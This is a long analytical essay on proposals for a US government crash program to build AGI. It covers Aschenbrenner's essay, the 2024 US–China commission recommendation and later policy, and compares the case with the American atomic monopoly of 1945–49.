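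The essay's most important argument for anyone who fears losing control of AI is that a lead gives a developer time for safety work. Aschenbrenner accepts that nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people. He thinks the problem can be solved but expects it to be most dangerous in the short period when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. A careful developer might then need to stop for six months, or devote much of its computing power to safety research. If a rival were two months behind, the developer would lose the race by stopping for six months, so it would keep going. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

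The argument justifies a crash program only if the program lengthens the lead and the people in charge then use that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner's plans for secrecy and for pooling the West's scientists and chips are reasons to expect a longer lead, though the outcome would also depend on how China responded. He says much less about whether officials would use the lead for safety. He imagines them with ambiguous safety results, considering a three-month delay, when they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle this competently, but he is confident that start-ups would do worse.

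Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a treaty instead of a race "fanciful". The superpowers could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats could win outright. He therefore wants the United States to seek agreement only once it is clearly going to win, when it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. His model for the allies is the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their atomic work, and his model for everyone else is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan's weakness is that China would have strong reason to disrupt it before the American lead became unbeatable, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes.

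Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in his forecast. His essay mentions a leveraged bet on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023. When the essay was published, he was starting an investment firm with backing from Patrick and John Collison, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. By October 2025 the fund had reached $1.5 billion, Fortune reported. An AI investor would profit if a government spent trillions on chips and power, but would also lose heavily if progress stalled, a bigger risk than most forecasters take.

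So far the essay has done better on technology than on politics. Edison's *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard written partly with AI, graded eight of the essay's main predictions in June 2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. This matters for the plan too, because a two-year lead is harder to keep if models that anyone can download stay close behind. The leading American labs are still private companies, but the essay's date for the government project is 2027 or 2028.

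### Manhattan Projects in the plural

In July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essay, allies of Donald Trump were drafting an executive order on AI that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) said the draft also called for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and for industry-led agencies to evaluate models and protect AI systems from foreign adversaries.

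By the Post's account, the draft argued only from rivalry. It was meant to replace an order from President Biden that required safety tests for the next generation of AI systems, and nothing in the report suggests that its drafters feared losing control of AI. They did not aim at AGI either, and used the Manhattan Project comparison loosely to describe several urgent and well-funded military programs.

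It is also unclear whose policy this was. An anonymous source said that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit led by former Trump officials, had been involved. The institute said the document was not its official position, and the Trump campaign referred the Post to a statement that only Trump and authorized staff spoke for him. The Post noted that more military spending on AI would probably benefit Anduril, Palantir and Scale, Pentagon contractors whose executives had close ties to the Republican Party.

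In November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort connected with his administration's plans for large scientific datasets. The order called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Hendrix 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*). Its aims were quite different from the weapons in the earlier draft and the superintelligence Aschenbrenner wrote about.

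The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank started by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, came closer to asking for an AGI program. It published its advice to the incoming president in January 2025, after the US–China commission, whose members included Jacob Helberg and Michael Kuiken, had made its recommendation. The think tank's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) proposed "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project to beat China and secure American dominance "for the next century".

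The memo's case depends on the claim that China is better organized for AGI, even though the United States leads in chips and models and had almost nine times as much private AI investment in 2023. Its evidence includes two Beijing institutes that openly pursue AGI, Xi Jinping's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese electricity generation about twice the American total. The memo gives no budget for either institute and describes one of them as working on "safe and controllable" AGI. Its evidence is good support for Chinese ambition but hardly shows a crash program. Its sources for the claim that the next level of AGI would arrive in 2025 are a blog post by Sam Altman of OpenAI and an article by the think tank's own president, Ylli Bajraktari.

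The memo recommends an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general, and a six-month steering committee modeled on the one that organized American weapons science in 1940. The National Security Council would prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems, and officials who work against the spread of chemical and biological weapons would take on AGI too. The memo mainly makes the building claim and adds some of the governance claim. Like the wartime project, its plan includes several efforts at once to improve the odds that one succeeds. But it also promises "conservative" funding and "affordable" action, terms that don't fit the original project. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AGI with PJ Maykish*, a podcast about the memo, names the Manhattan Project alongside two programs that didn't produce weapons, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed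 (the Covid vaccine effort). All three are examples of how to organize a large program.

The dangers in the memo are mostly weapons that AGI would make possible for rivals, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda, and loss of control is not among them. In a companion paper, *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, the Special Competitive Studies Project complains that the Pentagon often dwells on the risks of advanced AI instead of its opportunities. It also warns that by 2030 the armed forces might be only the fourth most powerful entity in America, behind three AI developers. Aschenbrenner also worried about private power, but he would merge the labs into a national project, while the think tank wants the Pentagon to protect them and help them advance.

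It is hard to say how much these proposals owe to Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a program, says that Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before his essay made it mainstream. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy* notes that Schmidt's think tank had published its own plan for technological victory a month before the essay, and infers that Washington was already moving that way. Both accounts are plausible, since an official could have taken the rivalry argument from either source. Schmidt later backed a different approach, joining Hendrycks and colleagues in March 2025 in proposing that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

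### The same fear and the opposite conclusion

Sexton (2025) gives a much shorter version of Aschenbrenner's argument in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. He says that building superintelligence is risky, but letting China build it first is riskier. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, likewise calls for the "Free World" to win the race to AGI. It accepts that existential risks would remain for any winner, and if they do, winning is at best a partial defense.

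Sexton's comparison also leaves out a third possibility, that nobody builds superintelligence for a long time. Barnett and Scher (2025) prefer that outcome in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and recommend that governments build the means to halt AI development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. They turned the plans of Aschenbrenner and Amodei into a scenario called the "US National Project", and rated its risks of war, loss of control and lasting tyranny as high. They rated it well only on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious users.

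Barnett and Scher agree with Aschenbrenner that AI could kill everyone and that leaving it to competing companies is untenable. They disagree with him about which of two very hard tasks looks less hopeless: getting rival powers to keep an agreement, or learning to control superintelligence during a race. Calling the danger nuclear in scale doesn't settle this, because a danger that large makes failure at either task more serious.

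Arguing from rivalry alone avoids this choice, and the argument has powerful supporters in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for policies that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. Such support is awkward for Aschenbrenner because his plan needs leaders who will give up part of a hard-won lead for safety, and a government that entered the race only to beat China would have little reason to do so.

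## The 2024 US–China commission's recommendation and what followed

Karp and Aschenbrenner made the argument from rivalry to a general audience. On 19 November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made it to Congress, which sets the federal budget, in its annual report. The first of the commission's 32 recommendations was to race to AGI.

### A body that can only advise

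Congress created the commission in October 2000, when it was opening up trade with China, to monitor the consequences. It reports every year on what the economic relationship means for American security and recommends legislation. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its members. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, chose Michael Kuiken, his former national security adviser. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, chose Leland Miller, who runs a firm that tracks the Chinese economy.

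The commission holds about six hearings and publishes some 800 pages a year, and its members then try to interest Congress and the executive branch in their ideas. It can't fund a program, order an agency to act or introduce a bill. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with Kuiken and Miller, Kuiken said that Congress spends its days on the "alligator closest to the boat", while the commission looks further ahead.

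Some of the commission's ideas do become law. Kuiken credited it with the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act, a bill to keep federal money away from certain Chinese biotechnology firms. Miller was less satisfied with progress on screening American investment in China, which two administrations had taken up but Congress had not made permanent. Congress passed versions of both soon afterwards, in the December 2025 defense authorization act. Both ideas were years old by then, so two years without a result doesn't prove that a recommendation has failed.

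### The text and its two instruments

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The vote covered hundreds of pages, so it doesn't prove that each of them wanted a race to AGI. But they also agreed on which ten recommendations mattered most, and the AGI program is first on that list, followed by a proposal to end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than $800.

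The commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Specifically, it proposed that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and related funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also proposed that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

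Federal agencies mostly get their money a year at a time and can't promise money they don't yet have. Multiyear authority relaxes this rule by letting an agency sign for several years of purchases at once, usually with compensation for the supplier if the government cancels. The Pentagon buys submarines and aircraft this way because a shipyard will invest in new equipment if it can count on the orders. An AI company with a long federal contract could likewise borrow against it to build a data center.

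The DX rating is part of the priority system under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A company that receives a rated order must generally accept it and fill it before its ordinary commercial orders. Most military orders carry the lower of the two ratings, DO. DX orders go ahead of those too, and the Pentagon reserves the rating for a few programs, such as the mine-resistant trucks it rushed to Iraq in 2007. General Groves sought the same privilege for the atomic bomb, and within days of taking charge in September 1942 he obtained the right to use AAA, the top wartime priority.

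A priority rating puts one customer ahead of others without adding to the supply. The factories that make most of the leading AI chips are in Taiwan, where an American rating has no legal force. In the United States, the big cloud and AI companies, which were the likely contractors for the new program, were already first in line for those chips in 2024. They would have gained more from priority for transformers, turbines and other electrical equipment, which would have put them ahead of power companies and other military programs.

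"Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is also very broad, and a priority rating works only if most orders don't have it. Early in the Second World War, American officials gave top ratings to so many orders that they had to invent higher ones, which is partly why Groves needed the AAA rating.

The commission proposed no budget, deadline or lead agency for the AGI program. Its recommendations on export controls were much more specific. They included a fellowship program, a task force with its own staff, and a rule giving the Commerce Department 30 days to tell Congress about certain licenses. The commission also did not ask for testing of the AI before use, protection against theft, or a plan for what the government should do with AGI once it had it. It left out both things that Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depended on, which were keeping the project's methods secret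 and spending part of the lead on safety work.

The commission's definition of AGI is also a practical problem because it sets two different standards. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first condition by matching an ordinary skilled person at everything, but only superintelligence, or something close to it, would meet the second. The trade publication MeriTalk misquoted the second condition, replacing "surpass" with "usurp".

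A contract needs a way to tell whether the supplier has delivered. Groves could test this by seeing whether the bomb exploded. Under the commission's definition, the official in charge of an AGI program could declare success as soon as a model matched skilled workers, or keep paying for years after that. The difference also matters for safety, because the danger of losing control is much greater with a system that outthinks everyone.

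### Kuiken's argument for going first

Kuiken told Axios in early 2025 that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, and he later told ChinaTalk that Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg had worked on it with him. Sims had been an aide in the first Trump White House, and Helberg was a senior adviser to Karp at Palantir at the time. Kuiken had come from Schumer's staff, so the proposal had backing in both parties from the start.

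Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". In the interview he didn't explain what the first mover would gain or how long the gain would last. Both affect how much a government should spend and what risks it should accept. A lead that brought a year of extra sales would justify much less spending and risk than one that let a country disarm every rival.

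As a further reason for the United States not to wait, he had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to announce "suddenly, one day" that it was further ahead than they had thought. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned this way about Germany in 1940. The argument is respectable, and the fact that nobody has found a Chinese crash program doesn't refute it, because the agencies might have missed one.

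But Frisch and Peierls also had a calculation that showed roughly what Britain had to build, while Kuiken had no such design for AGI. His assumption also supports, just as well, policies that don't require the United States to build AGI first. If the worry is that China will surprise the United States, the government could spend more on finding out what Chinese labs are doing, make it harder for them to get chips, or prepare defenses against the weapons that advanced AI might make possible.

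Axios asked Kuiken how he had taken account of the fear that people could lose control of AGI. He answered that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability", and that he would choose American democracy over the Chinese government any day. He compared the two governments as if either could control AGI, and so did not address the risk that neither could.

He did add that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them. The program he proposed offered an easy way to do so, because a government that pays for AI through contracts can make each payment depend on safety tests or reserve the right to stop the work. The commission asked for broad contracting powers but suggested no such conditions. Kuiken told Axios that it had left the contract details to the executive branch, so officials could still have added such conditions.

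Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, made a similar point when Axios asked about regulation. He thought the new administration would accept some rules as the technology developed. He said he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

Kuiken defended the plan's reliance on private companies by noting that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also run on contracts with industry. This is true of the construction work, but the Army owned the finished bombs. The commission didn't say who would own the AGI. If the companies kept it, the United States government would have paid for the capability without having it, contrary to what Kuiken told Axios he wanted. If the government took it, the companies would have to hand over the most valuable product they had ever made, and they would presumably want much more than a multiyear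 contract in return.

### The missing evidence

When the commission published its report, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". This went further than Kuiken, who asked people to assume, as a precaution, that China might be ahead. Helberg stated his claim as fact, so the commission should have been able to show its evidence.

A freelance journalist who went through the 793-page report found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages setting out the recommendation. The report's introduction lists artificial intelligence among the industries that Beijing wants to dominate, along with computer chips, aviation, batteries and robotics, but that is quite different from a crash program to build a machine smarter than any human. Only one of the commission's six public hearings in 2024 was about emerging technology. The others covered consumer products, military strategy,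 the Middle East, trade policy and stockpiling.

The journalist also found mistakes about AI. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as "a closed model". One sentence states that generative AI models transmit algorithms into text, audio and video. He thought such errors should make readers trust the report less. He also noticed the double definition of AGI. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

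One reader welcomed the criticism but thought much of it was weak. The journalist had cited a 2017 Chinese plan to show that Beijing was pursuing ordinary industrial policy. The reader replied that a seven-year-old public document reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately want now, and that someone can get a chatbot's name wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. The journalist answered that he had also cited more recent material, and that the commission had looked for evidence of a Chinese race and printed none, which gave people some reason to doubt that there was one.

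The reader is right about the errors, which suggest that nobody who knew the field well had checked the draft. That is embarrassing for a body asking for a vast AI program, but it has no bearing on what China was doing. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. Miller told ChinaTalk that the commission's staff often push back when a commissioner wants to print something they can't support, and its work on other subjects is detailed and well documented, so readers had good reason to expect the same of its first recommendation.

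The commissioners may have known more than they could publish, since they received classified briefings that year and put sensitive material in a classified annex. But Kuiken's account makes it unlikely that they had secret proof that China was racing. If the intelligence agencies had already reported that it was, he would hardly have needed to persuade his colleagues to act without waiting for the agencies.

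In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came much closer to the best American models than many Americans had expected. When Axios asked Kuiken whether this had increased his sense of urgency, he recalled his earlier warning about surprises, for which he deserved some credit. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a strong model, which is only part of what Helberg had claimed.

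### Quantum computers in 2025

In its next annual report, in November 2025, the commission proposed a race for a different technology. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. Quantum computers use the behavior of very small particles to do some calculations that would take ordinary computers far too long to be practical. A large enough one could break the encryption that now protects bank payments and government messages.

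This proposal was better developed than the one for AGI. It included a date and three fields in which the United States should aim for a practical advantage: codebreaking and encryption, drug discovery, and materials science. The commission asked for new laboratories and an institute to write quantum software. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that he and Miller had learned on a trip to the West Coast that such software barely existed.

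The reasoning was much the same as in 2024, but this time the commission put its main assumption in writing. It presumed, "for the purposes of this recommendation", that China was racing to build a quantum computer that could break codes, and that it was probably hiding its most advanced work. This is more candid than Helberg's remark to Reuters, because readers can see that the race was an assumption rather than a finding. The assumption is also very hard to disprove, because someone who already presumed concealment could take a failure to find a large Chinese program as a sign that it was well hidden.

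The commission warned that being first in quantum computing could have "irreversible strategic consequences". It had a specific advantage in mind: the first country with a codebreaking machine could read its rivals' secrets, including messages it had copied and stored years earlier. But a country that loses the race can still protect its future messages by switching to new forms of encryption that quantum computers should be unable to break. In the same recommendation, the commission asked Congress to fund that work. The 2024 proposal included no such defense against a rival's AGI, and the only protection it offered was to build AGI first.

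The commission was still interested in AI. It added AI in brackets to the sentence explaining why quantum computing matters, as another technology whose leader would gain a "likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), a Breaking Defense news report on the recommendations, describes the initiative as covering both technologies.

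For AI itself, the commission proposed tighter control of chips. It wanted the government to require tracking technology in the most advanced chips and to replace sales to China with a "rent" model, in which chips above a certain power would stay in data centers that Chinese customers could use only over the internet. The data centers' owners would check who their customers were and report suspicious use. A government could cut off a renter that turned out to be working for the Chinese military, whereas it can't recall a chip that is already in China. The plan would still let Chinese companies train models on American hardware, so it gives up some of the advantage an outright ban might bring.

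Controls of this kind are also easier to justify than a crash program when nobody knows how far away AGI is. The United States will have lost some business if AGI is decades off, but the government will have at least some idea of who is using the chips if AGI comes soon.

One of the commission's 2025 recommendations on technology competition with China is classified. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, jokingly asked Kuiken to blink twice if it was another Manhattan Project. Kuiken referred him to the annex, then brought up the AGI proposal, saying "we were way ahead of the curve". Schneider replied that "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had made government action unnecessary.

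### Data, chips and open models in 2026

Schneider exaggerated, but American technology companies were indeed spending so much on AI that a federal program would have to be enormous to speed them up by much. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google put at least $350 billion into AI equipment and buildings in 2025, more than ten times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. The major Chinese cloud companies spent less than $40 billion by the same estimate, although another bank's forecast for China was $98 billion. The American companies were already racing, so a state program could mainly add control over the direction of their work, which the commission had not asked for.

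Ngor Luong is a senior policy analyst on the commission's staff, and her paper is in some tension with the 2024 recommendation. She repeats the recommendation's definition of AGI without comment, but then explains that the Chinese phrase usually translated as AGI has a looser meaning. Chinese documents use it for AI that can do many kinds of work, and they focus more on making factories productive than on matching the human mind.

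On her account, the two countries have different theories of how to lead in AI. American companies bet on a few very large models and keep them private. Chinese companies mostly publish their models for anyone to use and charge little for their services. Programmers around the world adapt and improve these models, and by March 2026 they had made more than 100,000 variations on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. This is the first of the "two loops" in her title. In the second, factories and robots that run on cheap AI produce data about the physical world, which companies use to make better AI. American export controls affect the first loop by limiting access to chips, but have little effect on the second.

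Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or fell back on it because it couldn't get enough chips. A month later, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution was more definite, telling a House committee that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

A staff paper doesn't commit the commissioners, but a USCC press release repeated Luong's point that the two countries are pursuing "fundamentally different theories" of AI leadership. If they are, the program proposed in 2024 was designed to win a contest that China may not have entered, and would have done little about the one it had entered. A country could reach AGI first while most of the world's factories ran on its rival's software. People who expect AGI to bring military dominance would answer that factories won't matter much by then, so the disagreement is about how powerful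 AGI will be.

By the summer of 2026, Kuiken had become the commission's vice chair. *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as calling a national data strategy "our number one recommendation". American companies had used up most of the text on the open internet, and the commission feared that China was collecting data that couldn't be copied from websites, such as records from factories and industrial robots. China has had a National Data Administration since 2023, and Chinese firms can now list their datasets on regional exchanges. Two years earlier, Kuiken's first priority had been a program to build AGI itself, also out of worry that China would pull ahead.

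The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) appeared on 18 November, with Schriver now chair. It has a chapter on data and another on China's efforts to control every layer of AI, from silicon wafers to the weights of trained models. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), describes the report's 30 recommendations without mentioning an AGI program. According to the summary, the commission's main AI proposals concern data, chip exports and open-weight models.

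The data proposals include a national initiative to manage federal data and a rule that companies get people's consent before selling their personal information. Companies could not pass sensitive data to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction, even with consent. The commission also wanted Chinese open-weight models to have independent safety assessments and time-limited permits before Americans could use them in critical infrastructure, national security work or the handling of sensitive personal data. It had not asked for any assessment of the AGI it wanted the United States to build. Its concern in 2026 was spying and sabotage through foreign software, which is a real danger but has little to do with losing control of an American system.

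The chip proposal would have some of the same effects as the old DX rating. A company that wanted to export advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sale didn't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed. This capacity covers advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the specialized packaging that joins them, all of which are in short supply. The DX rating would have put a federal program ahead of other customers, including American ones. The new rule would restrict only Chinese customers, so American companies other than the chip sellers could accept it more easily.

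### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created an AGI program, although the proposal has had about as much chance as the commission's others to be included in a defense bill. The closest Congress has come is a provision in the defense act of December 2025 that requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee is to study how AGI might develop, what adversaries are doing about it, and how the armed forces should adopt and oversee advanced systems. It should have to consider the questions about control that the commission left out.

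The government does have contracts with leading AI companies, but of a different kind. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to put existing models to military use. The maximum total of $800 million is less than the big cloud companies spent on AI per day that year. There is no public sign of a DX rating for AI.

Officials have adopted the comparison much more than the program the commission recommended. Within months of the report, Energy Secretary Chris Wright was speaking of a "Manhattan Project 2", and his department promised on X to win it. In July 2025 the department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, where private companies could build AI data centers. The government would supply the land, and the companies would supply the money and decide what to run on the machines. During the war,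 the government largely paid for the Manhattan Project and decided what it would build.

The Genesis Mission is the most substantial of the programs to use the Manhattan Project name. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to link its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform. The department had to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and critical materials. It had 270 days from the order to try to show the platform working on at least one of them.

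An executive order can't appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the department. In December 2025, the department announced more than $320 million in investments, about 1% of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among two dozen organizations that agreed to collaborate.

Like the Manhattan Project, Genesis is a government effort with deadlines, and it uses laboratories that grew out of the bomb program. Its purpose is to help scientists make discoveries faster with AI, which is a sensible goal for a science agency and would be worth pursuing even if China had no AI industry. But Genesis is not an attempt to acquire AGI, and it is too small to be a crash program, so it does not carry out the commission's recommendation.

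The commission's belief in the value of being first has also persisted without the program it recommended. In September 2026, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration had adopted the commission's idea of a race but still left private companies to build the most advanced models.

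## The case for a crash program and its claim that being first wins

Kuiken thought it critical for the United States to be the first mover, but he never explained what the first mover would win. A full case for a crash program has to answer that and several other questions. Pieced together from its advocates, the argument has five premises:

1. A massed effort would bring AGI sooner.
2. Whoever has AGI first gains a decisive and lasting advantage over everyone else.
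3. A rival is racing for AGI and could get there first.
4. A state program would raise the odds that the United States wins, at an acceptable cost.
5. A rival's victory would be bad enough to justify the risks that remain, including loss of control.

Aschenbrenner defends all five premises, though not in this form. The argument fails if any one of them is false. The premises about China's plans, the cost of a program and the risks worth taking depend heavily on how the two governments react to each other. The other two premises are easier to test on their own, because the history of the atomic bomb offers some evidence on both.

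### What a massed effort can buy

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, point out that the United States could have put 40% of its GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb three years later. Nobody had discovered fission, so officials would not have known what to spend the money on. Ten years later, physicists had broken the problem into separate jobs, such as enriching uranium, that thousands of people could work on at once.

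Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how readily a problem divides into such jobs. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few people having one idea after another, and hiring more staff hardly helps. More money speeds up the work when the surface area is large. They describe AGI as being on a "runway" once an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could finish the remaining work within several years.

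Levin and Maas consider three possibilities. Researchers may need more basic discoveries before they reach the runway. They may already be on it, if larger versions of existing systems are enough. Or there may never be a runway, because the last step is a single idea that costs almost nothing to implement. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the first possibility most likely, partly because of investors' behavior. No AI lab had even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. Those companies would presumably have funded a lab that could show AGI was within reach.

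Private spending on AI now exceeds the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Levin and Maas estimated that this share, 0.4%, was equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the American economy of 2020, and they thought a project of this kind was effectively beyond private companies. The same share of today's economy is about $125 billion. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in one year, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). American technology firms have committed more than $500 billion a year to AI capital spending for 2025 to 2027, according to The Cipher Brief. That is about 1.6% of GDP. The two figures overlap, and much of the money pays for serving customers rather than building better models. But even a quarter of the larger figure would match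 the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

Investors and governments can both misjudge how close AGI is. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on a program that Levin and Maas regard as an early attempt at AGI. The agency thought the goal was within reach when the field barely understood the problem.

The other signs Levin and Maas suggest looking for are mixed. Developers can test many ideas quickly, and they have measured how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as they add data and computing power. Both facts favor a massed effort. But developers don't agree on which problems remain between present systems and AGI, or even on how to define AGI.

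The premise that massed effort would bring AGI sooner is hard for its supporters to defend. Federal money will help little if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, and if AGI depends mostly on scale, private companies are already moving quickly without that money.

A government might still help in ways that have little to do with money. The leading labs keep secrets from one another and must duplicate a good deal of work, so merging them would free researchers and computers. Officials could also speed up permits for power plants. But Levin and Maas see an advantage in pursuing several approaches at once, and a single national project might settle on one too early, though the Manhattan Project did not. A well-run program might well bring AGI somewhat sooner, but it seems much less likely to cut the wait from more than a decade to three or four years, as Levin and Maas had in mind.

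The first two premises are also in tension. Once building AGI is mainly known engineering, any country with enough money and chips can follow the same route. Levin and Maas expect a state that sees that a massed effort could reach AGI to reason that its rival could mount one too. So the better massed effort works, the shorter the winner's lead is likely to be, unless something about AGI itself stops others from following.

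### First, alone and dominant

Advocates of racing tend to conflate being the first to have the technology, having a monopoly on it until someone else has it, and having a decisive strategic advantage, which is the power to dominate every rival.

A country can be first to build a technology, have a monopoly on it or dominate its rivals without achieving all three. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 and had a monopoly for less than four months, but gained no dominance from it. In the Gulf War, the American-led coalition dominated Iraq even though Iraq also had tanks, aircraft and missiles. The second premise of the argument for a crash program requires all three at once, and it requires the dominance to last.

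In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner accepts that being first doesn't win with most military inventions. He says the United States could fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and still keep the balance of power, but he thinks superintelligence is different. The obvious test of his claim is the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs, since no other first mover has had a weapon so far beyond everyone else's.

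### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and had a monopoly for about four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Japan agreed to surrender within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union declared war on it in the same week, and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2005) argues in *Racing the Enemy* that the Soviet attack mattered more. In any case, Japan had already lost most of its navy and many of its cities, so its surrender is a poor guide to what a nuclear monopoly achieves against a strong rival.

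The Soviet Union is a better example. The Americans had surprisingly few bombs in the first years after the war. David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) lists two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. Official figures give about 170 for 1949. Until 1948 none was ready to drop. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and the Air Force had only about 30 aircraft that could carry it.

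In May 1949, near the end of the American nuclear monopoly, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to cause 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

Diplomats got little from the bomb either. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped it would make the Soviets easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, he joked to Vyacheslav Molotov that he might pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov gave no ground, and the meeting ended without agreement. By the time the American monopoly ended, communists had taken full control of Hungary and Czechoslovakia and were winning the civil war in China. The Soviet government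 had also rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

The hardest test of the American atomic monopoly came in June 1948, when Stalin cut the road, rail and canal routes to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber used at Hiroshima, but these had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly did not deter the blockade, but it may help explain why Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, which they could easily have done.

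Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

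Truman's government never adopted preventive war, but Marc Trachtenberg (1988) argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* that senior people took such ideas quite seriously in the years after the Soviet test, when the American lead in numbers was still large but losing value. By then an attack risked atomic retaliation, at least against America's allies.

Historians disagree about how much the American nuclear monopoly was worth. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, found little evidence that it won the United States any concessions. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it made Stalin more careful about using force, for fear of starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

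Melvyn Leffler (1992), in *A Preponderance of Power*, argues that the bomb had more influence. In his account, the monopoly gave American officials the confidence to take provocative steps in these years, including rebuilding western Germany, because they believed the Soviet Union would not respond with war.

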